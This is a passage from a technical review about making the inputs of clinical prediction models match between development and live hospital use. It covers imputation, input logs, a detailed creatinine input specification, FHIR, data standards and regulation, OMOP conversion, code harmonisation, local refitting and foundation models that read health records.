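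Tsvetanova and colleagues ran 600 scenarios 100 times each, with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation. They varied how often values were missing and why. When the live system would score patients with missing values, the only reliable choice was to use the same imputation method in development, validation and live use. When it would accept only complete records, multiple imputation that included the outcome worked well in development and validation, unless the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself.

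One study found that validating a model with multiple imputation, then filling gaps with averages in live use, gave misleading estimates of its performance. According to the study, published work often combines the two methods this way. The error depended mainly on the method used to fill gaps in validation, and much less on the method used in development. A hospital testing a model developed elsewhere should therefore fill gaps in its test data exactly as its live system will.

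Two methods are recommended for live systems that must handle missing values. Regression imputation estimates a missing value from the patient's other inputs, using a fixed equation with no random variation. The developers can publish the equation, and it works for one patient at a time. The other method fits a separate model for each combination of available inputs. This quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, because 12 inputs have 4,096 combinations, some of which will occur in very few patients.

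The team also tried the methods on 6,600 lung operations, with a model for death within 90 days. Lung function was missing for 18% of patients. Regression imputation and multiple imputation gave similar estimates of performance, while filling in averages could give quite different ones. Before the team received the data, the registry had removed every variable with more than 20% of its values missing, which may have made the differences smaller.

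The simulations assume that the validation data have the same pattern of missing values as the live data. This can be badly wrong. In the London study, fields that were nearly complete in past data were half empty in live use. Using the same imputation method does not solve this, because the model will rely on imputed values far more often than it did in testing.

### Training on the inputs the live system received

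Developers can avoid many of these mismatches by saving the exact inputs the live system used for each prediction, adding the outcomes when they become known, and training the next model on that log. Backdated entries, late corrections and gaps then appear in the training data as they will in use. Zinkevich recommends the practice in his guide for Google's engineers.

Some hospital systems already keep such logs. DEPLOYR stores the inputs, the time and the prediction together, and a second program looks up the outcome later. The German hospitals logged the same information, and Sun and colleagues ran other models on the saved inputs, which let them estimate how a model would perform live in a hospital without installing it there.

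The main drawback of a live log is the time it takes to collect enough cases, which depends on how common the outcome is and how soon it is known. At Michigan, a year of live scoring included 188 infections, compared with 1,589 in the development data. At that rate, a log would need more than eight years to collect as many cases. Stanford's models predict common results that are known soon after the order, and their five-week run covered 18,982 patients with a blood count, more than the 14,000 orders in the research data for that test.

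A smaller log is still useful for testing. Michigan's 188 cases were enough to estimate the live AUROC to within about ±0.03, but not to determine whether the data path had lowered it.

Logs are also limited to the inputs that somebody chose to save, so a new input starts with no history. If the hospital repairs a fault in the feed, the older part of the log no longer matches what the model will receive. Once doctors act on the predictions, a model trained on the log may underestimate the risk for patients like those who stayed well because they were treated. DEPLOYR can withhold predictions from doctors at random, which gives researchers a way to correct for this bias.

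Ötles and colleagues propose a more general solution, which is to keep enough history to reconstruct the hospital's database as it stood at any past moment. Netflix built such a system for its own models. According to Albu and colleagues, most health record systems do not keep a full history of changes, and when they do, extracts rarely include it. A hospital that starts storing every change today would still have to wait for outcomes, but it would not have to decide in advance which inputs a future model will need.

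## Writing an input specification

An input specification is a set of instructions for computing each of a model's inputs. A hospital needs one to run another hospital's model on its own record system, because a log of past inputs is useful mainly to the hospital that kept it. A good specification lets two programmers working independently get the same value for the same patient at the same moment.

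A short rule is rarely enough to specify an input. A programmer could follow QCovid's five-year limit for BMI exactly and still use a BMI recorded at age 14 for a 19-year-old.

### A full entry for serum creatinine

The entry below is for an invented model that scores every adult inpatient at 9:00 each morning. As in the earlier example, each mg/dL of creatinine adds 0.8 to the sum in the model's exponent. Units follow UCUM notation, which uses "u" for micro.

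| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and version | Creatinine, latest in 48 hours; version 1.3 |
| Concept | Concentration of creatinine in the blood, measured in a laboratory. Not eGFR and not creatinine clearance |
| Specimen | Serum or plasma. Not whole blood, urine or dialysis fluid |
| Accepted codes | LOINC 2160-0 (weight per volume) and 14682-9 (moles per volume), plus the local codes linked to them in the hospital's mapping table, version 7 |
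| Unit the model reads | mg/dL |
| Conversions | umol/L: divide by 88.4. mg/L: divide by 10. Any other unit, or none: reject the result. The extract delivers the raw value and unit, and only the input program converts |
| Look-back period | Sample taken no more than 48 hours before the prediction |
| Time of availability | Laboratory released the result before the prediction |
| Value taken | The latest sample that meets the conditions above. If two have the same sample time, the one released last. Ignore preliminary results |
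| Plausible range | 0.1 to 30 mg/dL after conversion |
| Action on a value outside the range or a rejected unit | Give no risk, log the result and alert the owner |
| Default when there is no result | 0.65 + 0.005 × age in years, + 0.2 for men, in mg/dL. Mark the input as estimated |
| Owner | A named engineer and a named clinical chemist, who review the entry whenever the laboratory changes a test, a code or a unit |

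The plausible range for creatinine has to be wide enough to include dialysis patients, so some numbers are plausible in both mg/dL and µmol/L. A result of 25 without a unit could be 25 mg/dL, which indicates severe kidney failure, or 25 µmol/L, which is unusually low (0.28 mg/dL). The entry therefore requires rejecting it.

Missing and rejected results need different treatment. On many mornings a patient has no recent creatinine because nobody ordered the test, so the default equation supplies a value. It gives a 70-year-old man 1.2 mg/dL, and the developers need to have used the same equation when they fitted the model. A rejected result suggests a fault. If the laboratory began sending µmol/L under the label mg/dL, nearly every result would exceed 30 and be rejected. Replacing them all with the default would give patients with failing kidneys an ordinary creatinine, and the hospital might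 not notice for months. Withholding the risk score makes the fault obvious on the first morning, but a patient with a real value above 30 gets no score until somebody checks.

The row on conversions also specifies where each conversion happens. Albu and colleagues note that staff may map clinical concepts inside the record software, during extraction or during preparation. Staff may also convert units at any of these stages, and if nobody records which one, two teams may both convert a value or each leave it to the other.

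### What a looser entry permits

Suppose the developers had written only "creatinine (mg/dL), most recent value in the past 48 hours". A 70-year-old man whose kidneys are failing has these results on a Wednesday:

| Sample taken | Result released | Test | Result | In mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:00 | Monday 15:10 | Laboratory, serum | 97 umol/L | 1.1 |
| Tuesday 7:00 | Tuesday 8:20 | Laboratory, plasma | 212 umol/L | 2.4 |
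| Wednesday 6:30 | Wednesday 6:35 | Bedside analyser, whole blood | 3.1 mg/dL | 3.1 |
| Wednesday 8:00 | Wednesday 9:40 | Laboratory, serum | 354 umol/L | 4.0 |

Under the full entry, the input at 9:00 on Wednesday is Tuesday's 2.4. If the patient's other inputs and the intercept add up to −3, his risk is 25%.

The short version can be followed correctly in two ways. A programmer working on the live system would probably use the bedside result of 3.1, which gives 37%. Another, working from the research database, would use the 4.0, which gives 55%, because its sample time is before 9:00, although the laboratory released it 40 minutes after the prediction.

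The full entry picks the oldest of these three values, which is the least accurate description of the man's condition at 9:00. That value is still the right input for this model because the developers estimated the 0.8 from values chosen the same way. If they think bedside results would improve the predictions, they should add them to the entry, refit the model and give both a new version number.

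### One program for training and serving

The main advantage of a prose specification is that people who don't program can read it, including the chemist who has to confirm the creatinine entry. But each team then writes its own code and decides for itself anything the prose leaves out. Rounding, for example, can easily be left out. Python and R round 44.5 to 44 because they round halves to the nearest even number, while most databases round it to 45. If a model uses rounded eGFR values and has a category for those below 45, a patient at 44.5 may be in that category in the development data but not in the live system.

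Engineers avoid this by having training and serving run the same program. For creatinine, the program would receive a patient's results, each with its code, unit, specimen, status, sample time and release time, along with the patient's age and sex and the prediction time. It would return one number and a flag showing whether it is an estimate. The caller must supply the prediction time, because a program that used the computer's clock would work at the bedside but not in training, where it has to run for thousands of past moments.

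Numbers that come from the development data, such as those in the default equation or the mean and standard deviation for standardising, have to be deployed with the program. Google's TFX platform does this by storing the preparation steps inside the trained model. Zinkevich advises teams to reuse code between training and serving wherever they can, and to avoid writing the two in different programming languages. Albu and colleagues say that hospital engineers typically reuse the extraction queries or code when a model goes live. They also recommend automated tests for both the extraction and the preparation code.

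A shared program treats identical inputs identically, but training and serving may still give it different inputs. Reusing a query works if both read the same database. At Michigan they read different ones, and in that case each source needs its own code to convert the data into the form the shared program expects. This code can reintroduce mistakes. For example, if the research extract has no release times and a programmer uses sample times instead, the shared program will accept the 4.0 in training even though the program itself contains no error.

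A mistake in the shared program does no harm as long as it affects every result the same way in training and serving. Suppose the program converts creatinine from µmol/L to mg/dL by dividing by 80 instead of 88.4, and the developers' laboratory reported only in µmol/L. The coefficient is then fitted to values about 10% too high. It will be wrong for a new hospital whose laboratory reports in mg/dL, because those results are not converted.

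### Value sets with versions

For diagnoses, the specification consists mostly of codes, given either as a fixed list or as a rule based on the SNOMED CT hierarchy. A fixed list doesn't change by itself, but it misses codes added later, which is how the Boston amiodarone rule failed. A rule picks up new codes automatically, including unwanted ones, as when the code for post-concussion syndrome put patients on the dementia register.

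The safest practice is to store the rule for selecting codes, the terminology release and the resulting list. When a new release arrives, software can run the rule again and compare the two lists, so a clinician needs to read only the differences. Retired codes should normally stay in the list, because a diagnosis from 2009 still has its 2009 code unless somebody converted the record.

Knowing the version does not show how doctors use a code. A correct code list will not help either if someone links it to the wrong codes in the local software, as happened with QRISK2.

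### FHIR

Hospitals increasingly exchange records through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for structuring messages about patients, tests, drugs and so on. Albu and colleagues describe it as the usual format for data passed between a record system and a prediction service. A laboratory result is sent as an "Observation", which has fields matching several rows of the creatinine entry.

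| Row in the entry | Field in a FHIR Observation |
|---|---|
| Accepted codes | code |
| Specimen | specimen |
| Unit | the unit code inside valueQuantity |
| Time of the sample | effectiveDateTime |
| Time of availability | issued |
| Final or preliminary | status |
| Look-back period, value taken, plausible range, default | none |

FHIR also has a format for value sets, which can hold both the rule and the resulting list. For the rows without a field, developers can write conditions such as "latest final creatinine from the past 48 hours" in Clinical Quality Language, which software can run on FHIR data. This comes closest to a specification that a second hospital could run without rewriting.

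A valid FHIR message can still be a poor model input, because the base standard allows a sender to leave out the release time, use a local code and give the unit only as free text. National versions are stricter on some of these points, and the American one expects LOINC codes for laboratory tests. When a laboratory corrects a result, a FHIR server normally returns the new version, and the old one is available only if the server keeps a history. An extract made through FHIR in March may therefore contain different values from those a model read in January.

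In the United States, live inputs will probably arrive through FHIR-based interfaces more and more often. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs federal certification of health record software. Its latest rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), drops many older requirements to concentrate on these interfaces, though ONC acknowledges that FHIR needs more work for some uses.

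### Comparing two variables without seeing any patients

A hospital can compare a developer's specification with a description of its own data to look for mismatches before it moves any patient records. Gilani, Wei and colleagues (2025) set out a scheme for this kind of comparison in *CMEO*. They built it for iCARE4CVD, a European project that aims to combine more than 50 cardiovascular studies, because privacy rules often prevent researchers from opening patient data while they decide which variables match. The scheme needs only metadata describing each variable's code, unit, permitted categories and time of measurement.

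For each pair of variables, software or a researcher records whether the codes are the same or neighbours in a hierarchy, whether the units are compatible, convertible or incompatible, whether the measurements come from comparable points in the study, and how far the categories overlap. The report also covers whether one variable can be calculated from others, as BMI can from height and weight, and what conversion is needed. The pair then goes into one of five categories. The examples in the table are from the paper, and the last column applies them to a finished prediction model.

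| Category | Example | For a model with fixed coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete match, identical | Heart rate at baseline in both datasets | Use the value as it is |
| Complete match, compatible | Creatinine in µmol/L and in mg/dL | Convert it |
| Partial match, proximate | Smoking as never/current and as never/former/current | Find out where the development data put ex-smokers |
| Partial match, tentative | Bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical conduction) as yes/no and by type | Types can become yes/no, but yes/no can't become types |
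| Not applicable | "Dietary sodium advice given?" and sodium in serum | Treat the input as unavailable |

(The paper gives the heart rate in mmHg, a unit of pressure. If both datasets had this mistake in their metadata, the scheme would call them identical.)

Gilani and colleagues tried the matching on two heart-failure trials, TIME-CHF and GISSI-HF. They found 504 candidate pairs, all of which two clinical experts reviewed and accepted. The paper is meant to report only identical matches, but some of the listed pairs are looser. Oedema (swelling from fluid) is a yes/no variable in one trial and a grade in the other. A beta-blocker dose in TIME-CHF is matched with a variable for atenolol, which is one of several beta-blockers. The team kept the oedema pair as usable "depending on the analysis plan", which is reasonable for pooled research, where analysts can adapt their method to the data.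 A finished model can't be adjusted this way, so a hospital should accept only the two kinds of complete match without further work.

Metadata can also show how each dataset marks missing values. In TIME-CHF, 9 marks a missing oedema grade, 99 or 9999 marks a missing sodium, and one variable uses 0. A range check would reject a sodium of 9999, but 99 mmol/L is barely possible in a critically ill patient, so a program not programmed to recognise these codes could treat a missing result as an emergency. A specification should list the missing-value codes for every source.

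The scheme can detect only conflicts that appear in the descriptions. If the hospital's data dictionary lists mg/dL but the laboratory sends µmol/L, the two descriptions still match. The listed attributes also don't include when a value reaches the record, so the 4.0 that arrived at 9:40 would pass too.

### What the reporting guidelines require

TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. Under the checklist, authors should define every predictor, including how and when it was measured, describe how they cleaned the data and handled missing values, and give enough of the model for others to calculate predictions. The item closest to an input specification is that authors should also explain how users should handle poor or unavailable input data when running the model.

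People who appraise such studies can use PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) to judge, among other things, whether the researchers defined and assessed the predictors in the same way for all participants and without knowing the outcome, and whether the predictors will be available when the model is meant to be used. The question about availability, if applied strictly, would count against the many hospital models that Ramadan and colleagues found to use diagnosis codes from the same stay.

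Both allow the mismatches in the creatinine example. An author can define a predictor as "serum creatinine in mg/dL, latest value in the 48 hours before prediction" and satisfy most reviewers without giving a code list or mentioning release times. Most of the appraisal questions also concern consistency within a study, while a training-serving mismatch is a difference between the study and the hospital that later uses the model.

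Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, checked 152 studies against the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. The median study met about 39% of the items, and only about 5% specified the model fully. Newer papers may do better, but a hospital that wants a full specification will usually have to ask the developers for it.

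### What the law requires

Since January 2025, certified record software in the United States that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes" describing the model. For development data and inputs, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists the criteria for including patients in the training data, how relevant those data are to the intended setting, and whether the model uses any of a set of named variables, such as race, sex or date of birth. These are minimum requirements, and they don't extend to the inputs' units, codes, look-back periods or defaults. A vendor could therefore comply in full without specifying which creatinine measurement a hospital should send.

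In early December 2026, this label, also known as a model card, is still required, but the requirement has only weeks left. ONC's proposed rule, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would "fully remove" the model card requirements. The final rule removes only 14 criteria but still ends the model card requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep the source attributes up to date. ONC published the rule on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, except for a few amendments that follow on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

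According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC justified the removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor such tools. That objection seems right, since the person connecting the model to the laboratory feed can use a description of the training data, even if a doctor on a night shift cannot. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again at each model update. Hospitals that do so should also ask for the input specification, which the attributes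 never included.

Under the nondiscrimination rule, hospitals that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This requires at least a list of each model's inputs, but not their definitions.

The FDA regulates some prediction software as a medical device. Other software is exempt, partly on the condition that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. FDA guidance from 2022, revised in January 2026, advised developers relying on this exemption to identify the required inputs and explain in plain language how users should obtain them and what quality the data must have. This advice is closer to an input specification than anything in the certification rule, but it is not binding and doesn't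 prescribe a format.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs a conformity assessment by an outside body, which covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Article 10 requires providers to manage their training and test data properly, including documenting where the data came from, how they prepared them and what they assume the data measure. Article 13 is more directly useful because it requires the instructions for use to include specifications for the input data where appropriate. Under Article 26, a hospital that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act divides responsibility between developer and hospital much as a good specification does, but it doesn't define how detailed the specification has to be.

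The Act's original text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so it is worth checking the consolidated version of the Act before planning around either date.

In England, the clinical safety standards for health software are DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that install and use the software. In its reply to the coroner about Alexander Reid, NHS England wrote that all NHS health IT systems must comply with them under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, and that they cover hazards from entering and transmitting patient data. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

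Neither DCB0129 nor DCB0160 prescribes what an input specification should contain. A hospital that installs the creatinine model could still enter "laboratory changes its unit" in its hazard log under DCB0160, listing the rejection rule as the control and the two named owners as the people responsible. The manufacturer's log under DCB0129 would contain the hazards that the manufacturer can control, such as a missing code in the value set. Hazards that arise between organisations, like the faulty code mapping in QRISK2, can easily be missing from every log unless the specification assigns them to someone.

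## Common data models, local retraining and models that read raw records

Each hospital has its own codes, units and software, so someone has to match a model's inputs to the local records at every hospital that uses it. Developers have five main ways to deal with this. They can ask every hospital to convert its records to one format, use statistics to match coding habits across hospitals, refit the model at each hospital, build a model that reads nearly raw records, or choose so few inputs that people can check each one by hand.

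### Converting every hospital to one format

A common data model is a shared set of tables and codes. One of the most widely used is OMOP, named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership. It has separate tables for data such as visits, diagnoses, drugs and measurements, and can draw on more than 8 million concepts, according to the review *Clinical Research Informatics*.

*Bridging Gaps in Standards for the Secondary Use of Health Data* lists the tools that one project uses to convert hospital data to OMOP. White Rabbit scans a hospital's database and lists its contents. Staff decide where each field belongs in OMOP. Usagi suggests a standard concept for each local code by comparing their names, and a person accepts or corrects the suggestion. A script then moves the data, and other programs check the result.

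A creatinine result of 212 µmol/L is stored as a row with the patient's number, the concept for serum creatinine, the value, the concept for the unit and a time. The row can also keep the hospital's own code. If that code has no standard equivalent, the row gets concept 0, so a search for the standard creatinine concept won't find the row.

The OMOP measurement table has one time per result, by convention the time closest to when the sample was taken. It has no standard field for the release time. A model trained on an OMOP extract could therefore use a result before the laboratory had released it, as with the creatinine of 4.0 in the earlier example.

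Conversion can also lose clinical detail or split one condition into two. *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) mapped 198 archetypes from openEHR, a standard for detailed clinical records, and looked for information that OMOP can't hold. An archetype defines how to record one clinical concept, such as blood pressure. *Addressing Data Quality Challenges in Lung Cancer Data* describes a hospital that used the code C34.10 for cancer in the upper lobe of the lung, while the data dictionary had only C34.1. The codes mean the same thing but ended up under different OMOP concepts, so a value set with only one of those concepts would miss patients. The hospital also kept smoking status in a text box shared with alcohol and drug use, so filling a "smoker" input required interpreting the text first.

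Drugs typed as free text are another weak point. *EHR2Trace* (2026), a conversion system its developers tested on three hospital datasets, mapped 129 of 139 such terms to standard drug codes. Of those mappings, 93.8% matched a reviewer's choice, so about 121 of the 139 terms (87%) were mapped correctly. The system keeps the original code for entries it can't map, so analysts can still find them.

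Reports on data conversions often give only the share of rows converted. *Migrating longitudinal African mental health data* reports more than 99.9% for each type of data from 14 studies. The script lost almost no rows, but a row mapped to the wrong concept also counts as converted. *Adoption of the OMOP CDM for Cancer Research using Real-world Data*, a review, found that 11 of the studies that mapped data reported a direct check of the mapping's quality and 12 did not. The most common check was the share of rows converted.

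### Same tables, different contents

Even a correct conversion can't supply data that a hospital never sent. *Data quality considerations for evaluating COVID-19 treatments using real world data* (Sidky, Young and colleagues, 2023) examined the N3C records of patients in hospital with Covid-19. N3C had converted all the data to OMOP from four common data models. Across 67 data partners, the share of patients with at least one recorded body temperature ranged from 0 to 100%, with a median of 41.4%. Hospitals take the temperature of nearly every inpatient, so most of the gaps must have arisen on the way to the database. Some of the original data models had no place for vital signs.

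To get data good enough to study a drug's effects, the team kept only 15 of the 67 partners, with 43,462 of 307,193 patients. Of the patients kept, 57% still had no creatinine result, so a model with creatinine as an input would have used a default value for them.

Germany's university hospitals had a similar experience with a shared FHIR specification. Kesselmeier, Thalheim and colleagues (2026), in *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, sent the same analysis scripts to ten hospitals, which ran them on nearly 800,000 stays. The specification required each record to identify the patient but not the hospital stay, so the scripts often had to infer the stay from dates. Staff had entered many events late, and the team often couldn't tell whether a drug came before or after a suspected side effect. It gave up on analyzing doses because the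 specification allowed several very different ways to record a drug's ingredients.

Common data models also take a lot of work. Bookman, Cimino and colleagues (2021), in *Research informatics and the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 60 American research centres. Centres with a common data model supported three on average, because the five main models don't readily work together. Before the pandemic, 23 of 56 centres refreshed their research database monthly and 16 refreshed it daily. A hospital that wants to run a prediction model on OMOP data therefore usually has to convert its live feed too, using the same mappings.

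Bookman and colleagues still make a good case for common data models. Hospitals can share code for selecting patients and making predictions, the variables no longer depend on the software vendor, and tested scripts for checking data already exist. Researchers can also test a model in many places quickly. *Comparing penalization methods for linear models on large observational health data* developed models on each of five American databases and tested each model on the other four. But easy access to thousands of standard variables encourages developers to use too many. A Danish study, *Prediction of 30-day, 90-day, and 1-year mortality after colorectal cancer surgery*, produced models with 419, 561 and 581 inputs, which it describes as infeasible for clinical use.

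### Matching coding habits by statistics

Doctors in two hospitals can use the same code system differently. In *Statistical methods to harmonize electronic health record data across healthcare systems*, Shi, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured this in two branches of the American health organisation Kaiser Permanente, Washington and Northwest (in Oregon). Both had already converted their data to the Sentinel common data model. They compared 74,475 patients with diabetes in Washington and 64,231 in Northwest, all aged 50 or over. The two groups had similar average age and health.

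Of the 65,935 codes in use, 13% differed significantly in frequency between the two branches after adjustment for patient characteristics. About one code in ten was more than five times as common in one branch as in the other. For example, the two branches used cataract codes almost equally overall (a ratio of 1.03) but differed in their use of the individual codes.

| Code | Uses in Washington | Uses in Northwest |
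|---|---|---|
| Unspecified secondary cataract | 561 | 1,144 |
| Other secondary cataract, both eyes | 3,952 | 636 |
| Past cataract removal, right eye | 3,950 | 199 |
| Artificial lens present | 35,888 | 44,526 |

The difference came largely from billing. Outside providers, who need specific codes to get paid, produced 47% of Washington's ophthalmology codes but only 0.5% of Northwest's. If a model fitted in Washington used "past cataract removal, right eye" as an input, very few Northwest patients would have that code in their records.

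To match the codes, the team borrowed a method from machine translation. It begins by measuring how often two codes occur together in patients' records, compared with chance:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two codes occur together with how often they would by chance. If 10% of patients have code a and 5% have code b, 0.5% would have both by chance. If 2% have both, the ratio is 4 and the PMI, its natural logarithm, is 1.39. The method condenses each code's PMI values into a list of numbers, called a vector, so codes that appear in similar records get similar vectors.

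The two branches' vectors aren't directly comparable because each set has its own arbitrary orientation, so the team rotated one set to fit the other as closely as possible. It then matched each Washington code to the Northwest code in the same clinical category whose vector pointed in the most similar direction. Most of the specific Washington codes matched the same code or a less specific one in Northwest. In one plain error, the codes for past cataract removal in the left eye, the right eye and an unspecified eye all matched the right-eye code. Taking the two best matches, or all matches above a threshold, avoids forcing each code into a single match.

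There is no list of correct answers for such a mapping, so Shi and colleagues tested it by training a classifier to guess a patient's branch from the cataract codes. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean that the classifier could not tell the branches apart. The AUROC was 0.715 before the mapping and 0.586 after it, and two variants of the method lowered it to 0.556 and 0.533.

The team acknowledges that if Washington's patients really did have more eye operations, a mapping that hid the difference would score better on this test. The test also covered only cataract codes, and the study did not try a prediction model on the mapped data. Mapping codes also can't supply missing data. HbA1c was missing for 42% of Washington patients and 5% of Northwest patients, partly because Washington's record doesn't capture tests from outside clinics.

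The method's main advantage is that hospitals only have to share summary counts, not patient records. It can cover thousands of codes, too many to compare by hand, and it keeps individual codes instead of merging them into broad groups. It would probably be most useful for finding suspicious codes for a clinician to check.

### Refitting the model in each hospital

Refitting the model at each hospital leaves the data unchanged and gives coefficients that suit that hospital's records. If one hospital's creatinine values are 88.4 times larger, its creatinine coefficient becomes 88.4 times smaller and the predicted risks stay the same. The intercept absorbs a constant difference between hospitals' blood pressure monitors. The best argument for refitting is that it corrects such differences even when nobody knows they exist. It also adapts the model to local patients and care, which converting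 the data cannot do.

Refitting can't recover information that the inputs have lost. In the earlier diabetes example, the risk was 13% for the 1,000 patients with diabetes and 7% for the other 9,000. If the value set misses 100 of those with diabetes, the model groups them with the 9,000, and refitting gives everyone in that group its average risk of 7.1%. The predicted total is then right, but the model still predicts about half the true risk for the 100 patients.

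The new coefficients are also correct only while the local difference lasts. If the laboratory changes its unit a year later, the refitted model fails just as the original would have. Refitting again soon afterwards helps only partly, because most of the training data still have the old unit. This happened in the Boston intensive care units, where Nestor and colleagues retrained their models every year and most still didn't recover quickly from the 2008 change of codes. Correcting a faulty value set can cause the same failure, because a model that has adapted to the fault makes wrong predictions until somebody refits it.

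Small hospitals have too few cases to retrain a model reliably. Kamran, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Early identification of patients admitted to hospital for covid-19*, tested a model at 12 hospitals outside Michigan. The six smallest together had 607 admissions in a year, and 92 of these patients deteriorated within five days, or about 15 per hospital. With 15 cases among 100 patients, a hospital can't reliably adjust the intercept, let alone refit dozens of coefficients. The 95% confidence interval for the average odds runs from about 0.6 to 1.7 times the estimate, so adjusting the intercept could easily make good predictions worse. The German project had a related problem and included a hospital's regression only if the fitting procedure had reached a stable solution.

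Training on more data from elsewhere can work better than training on local data. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* tested language models that predict readmission in a Boston hospital. Lang1, a model built for clinical use, had an AUROC 1.2% higher after further training on the Boston data than after training on New York data. Llama-3.2, a general model, did 2.5% better with the New York data, probably because that dataset had more labelled examples.

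### Reading events as text

Some newer models read a patient's whole record as a series of events. They are called foundation models because developers train them once, usually to predict the next event, and then adapt them to many tasks. Most have a fixed vocabulary, with entries such as "creatinine, highest tenth of values", and drop any event that isn't in it, so they often still depend on a common data model. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) had to convert the records of 99,884 Italian admissions to OMOP before they could test an American model on them (*Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*). In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), a language model matched local codes to standard ones before training, which saves labour but produces a fixed dictionary that goes out of date.

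PORTER, a model from a children's hospital in Toronto, avoids the vocabulary by reading each event's description. Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), in *PORTER*, turn a phrase such as "Measurement: creatinine" into a vector with a text model that already places similar medical terms close together. The number goes through a separate path. If the record gives the laboratory's normal range, the model uses the result's position within it:

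position = (result − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

A creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL has the position 0.57 within a normal range of 0.6 to 1.3 mg/dL. In µmol/L, the value is 88.4 and the range is 53 to 115, so the position is also 0.57. The unit cancels out, so no conversion is needed. The same would be true of D-dimer, where unlabelled units are hard to detect. The position then scales and shifts the description's vector.

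This works only if the range is present and in the same unit as the result. Without a range, the model uses ln(1 + result)/7, which is 0.10 for a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL and 0.64 for the same sample reported in µmol/L. The model also caps the position at 3, so with the range above, it treats every creatinine over 2.7 mg/dL the same, whether 3 or 10. If a laboratory revises its normal range, the input for the same result changes.

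Guo and colleagues compared PORTER with an otherwise similar fixed-vocabulary model and with models trained from scratch on the target data. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Test | PORTER | Fixed vocabulary | Trained on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto, OMOP names, 74 tasks | 0.884 | 0.884 | – |
| Toronto, the hospital's own names, same tasks | 0.848 | Could not run | 0.873 |
| Boston (MIMIC), 36 tasks | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.848 |

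The second row simulates a common training-serving mismatch, in which developers train on OMOP data and the live feed uses local names. Patients, events and outcomes were identical, but only two descriptions matched exactly. The change of names alone lowered AUROC by 0.036. Guo and colleagues say that PORTER kept 97.1% of the AUROC of the model trained on the local names. That percentage makes the loss look small because guessing already scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5, PORTER kept 93%.

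In Boston, the fixed-vocabulary model dropped 69% of events and still came within 0.013 of PORTER, another sign that much of the information in a health record overlaps. PORTER also needed some local data. The team fitted its last step, a logistic regression for each task, on labelled Boston records, and seems to have done the same with the renamed Toronto records.

A version of PORTER that received each value, unit and normal range as text scored 0.801 in Boston, slightly below a version that received no numbers (0.804).

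The models in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (Hur, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) mark each digit of a number with its place, so 212 becomes a 2 in the hundreds, a 1 in the tens and a 2 in the units. They treat the unit of measurement, if the record has one, like any other word in the event. They therefore have to learn from examples that creatinine values of 1.0 mg/dL and 88.4 µmol/L are the same.

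The team used seven datasets, mostly from intensive care, from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. They used a language model to translate Dutch and German words into English, and compared text models with a conventional model that used 48 variables matched by hand.

| | Trained on one dataset | Trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|
| 48 variables matched by hand | 0.780 | 0.774 |
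| Best text model, translated | 0.776 | 0.788 |

Pooling the data improved the text model but not the conventional one. The text model's lead over the best conventional result was small, at 0.008, and it could also read each patient's history from before intensive care. All seven hospitals contributed training data, so the table doesn't show how the model would perform at a new hospital. The text and conventional models performed about equally well when moved to a new hospital and adapted with 10% of its data.

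Hur and colleagues argue that text models suit smaller hospitals, which can't afford the clinicians and engineers that an OMOP conversion needs. This seems fair if somebody can supply labelled cases. But both studies measured only AUROC, which can miss the errors in predicted risk that faulty inputs cause. A model that reads the whole record also has no short list of inputs to specify, so renaming any field could change its predictions.

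### Nine inputs out of 2,686

Kamran and colleagues at Michigan tested M-CURES, a model that estimates every four hours whether a Covid-19 patient on oxygen will deteriorate within the first five days of a hospital stay. Deterioration means death, mechanical ventilation, high-flow oxygen or drugs to support blood pressure. Because there were few Covid-19 patients at first, the team trained the model on 35,040 earlier admissions for breathing problems.

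The record contained 2,686 variables. The team removed those that were often missing, those that clinicians thought might be linked to the outcome by accident, and composite scores that other hospitals might calculate differently. Statistical selection then reduced the rest to nine: age, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, oxygen flow, the type of oxygen monitoring, the angle of the bed, the patient's position during blood pressure measurement, and two blood gas results. The software turns these into 88 yes-or-no features, including whether staff took a measurement, so it needs no imputation. The prediction is the average of 500 logistic regressions.

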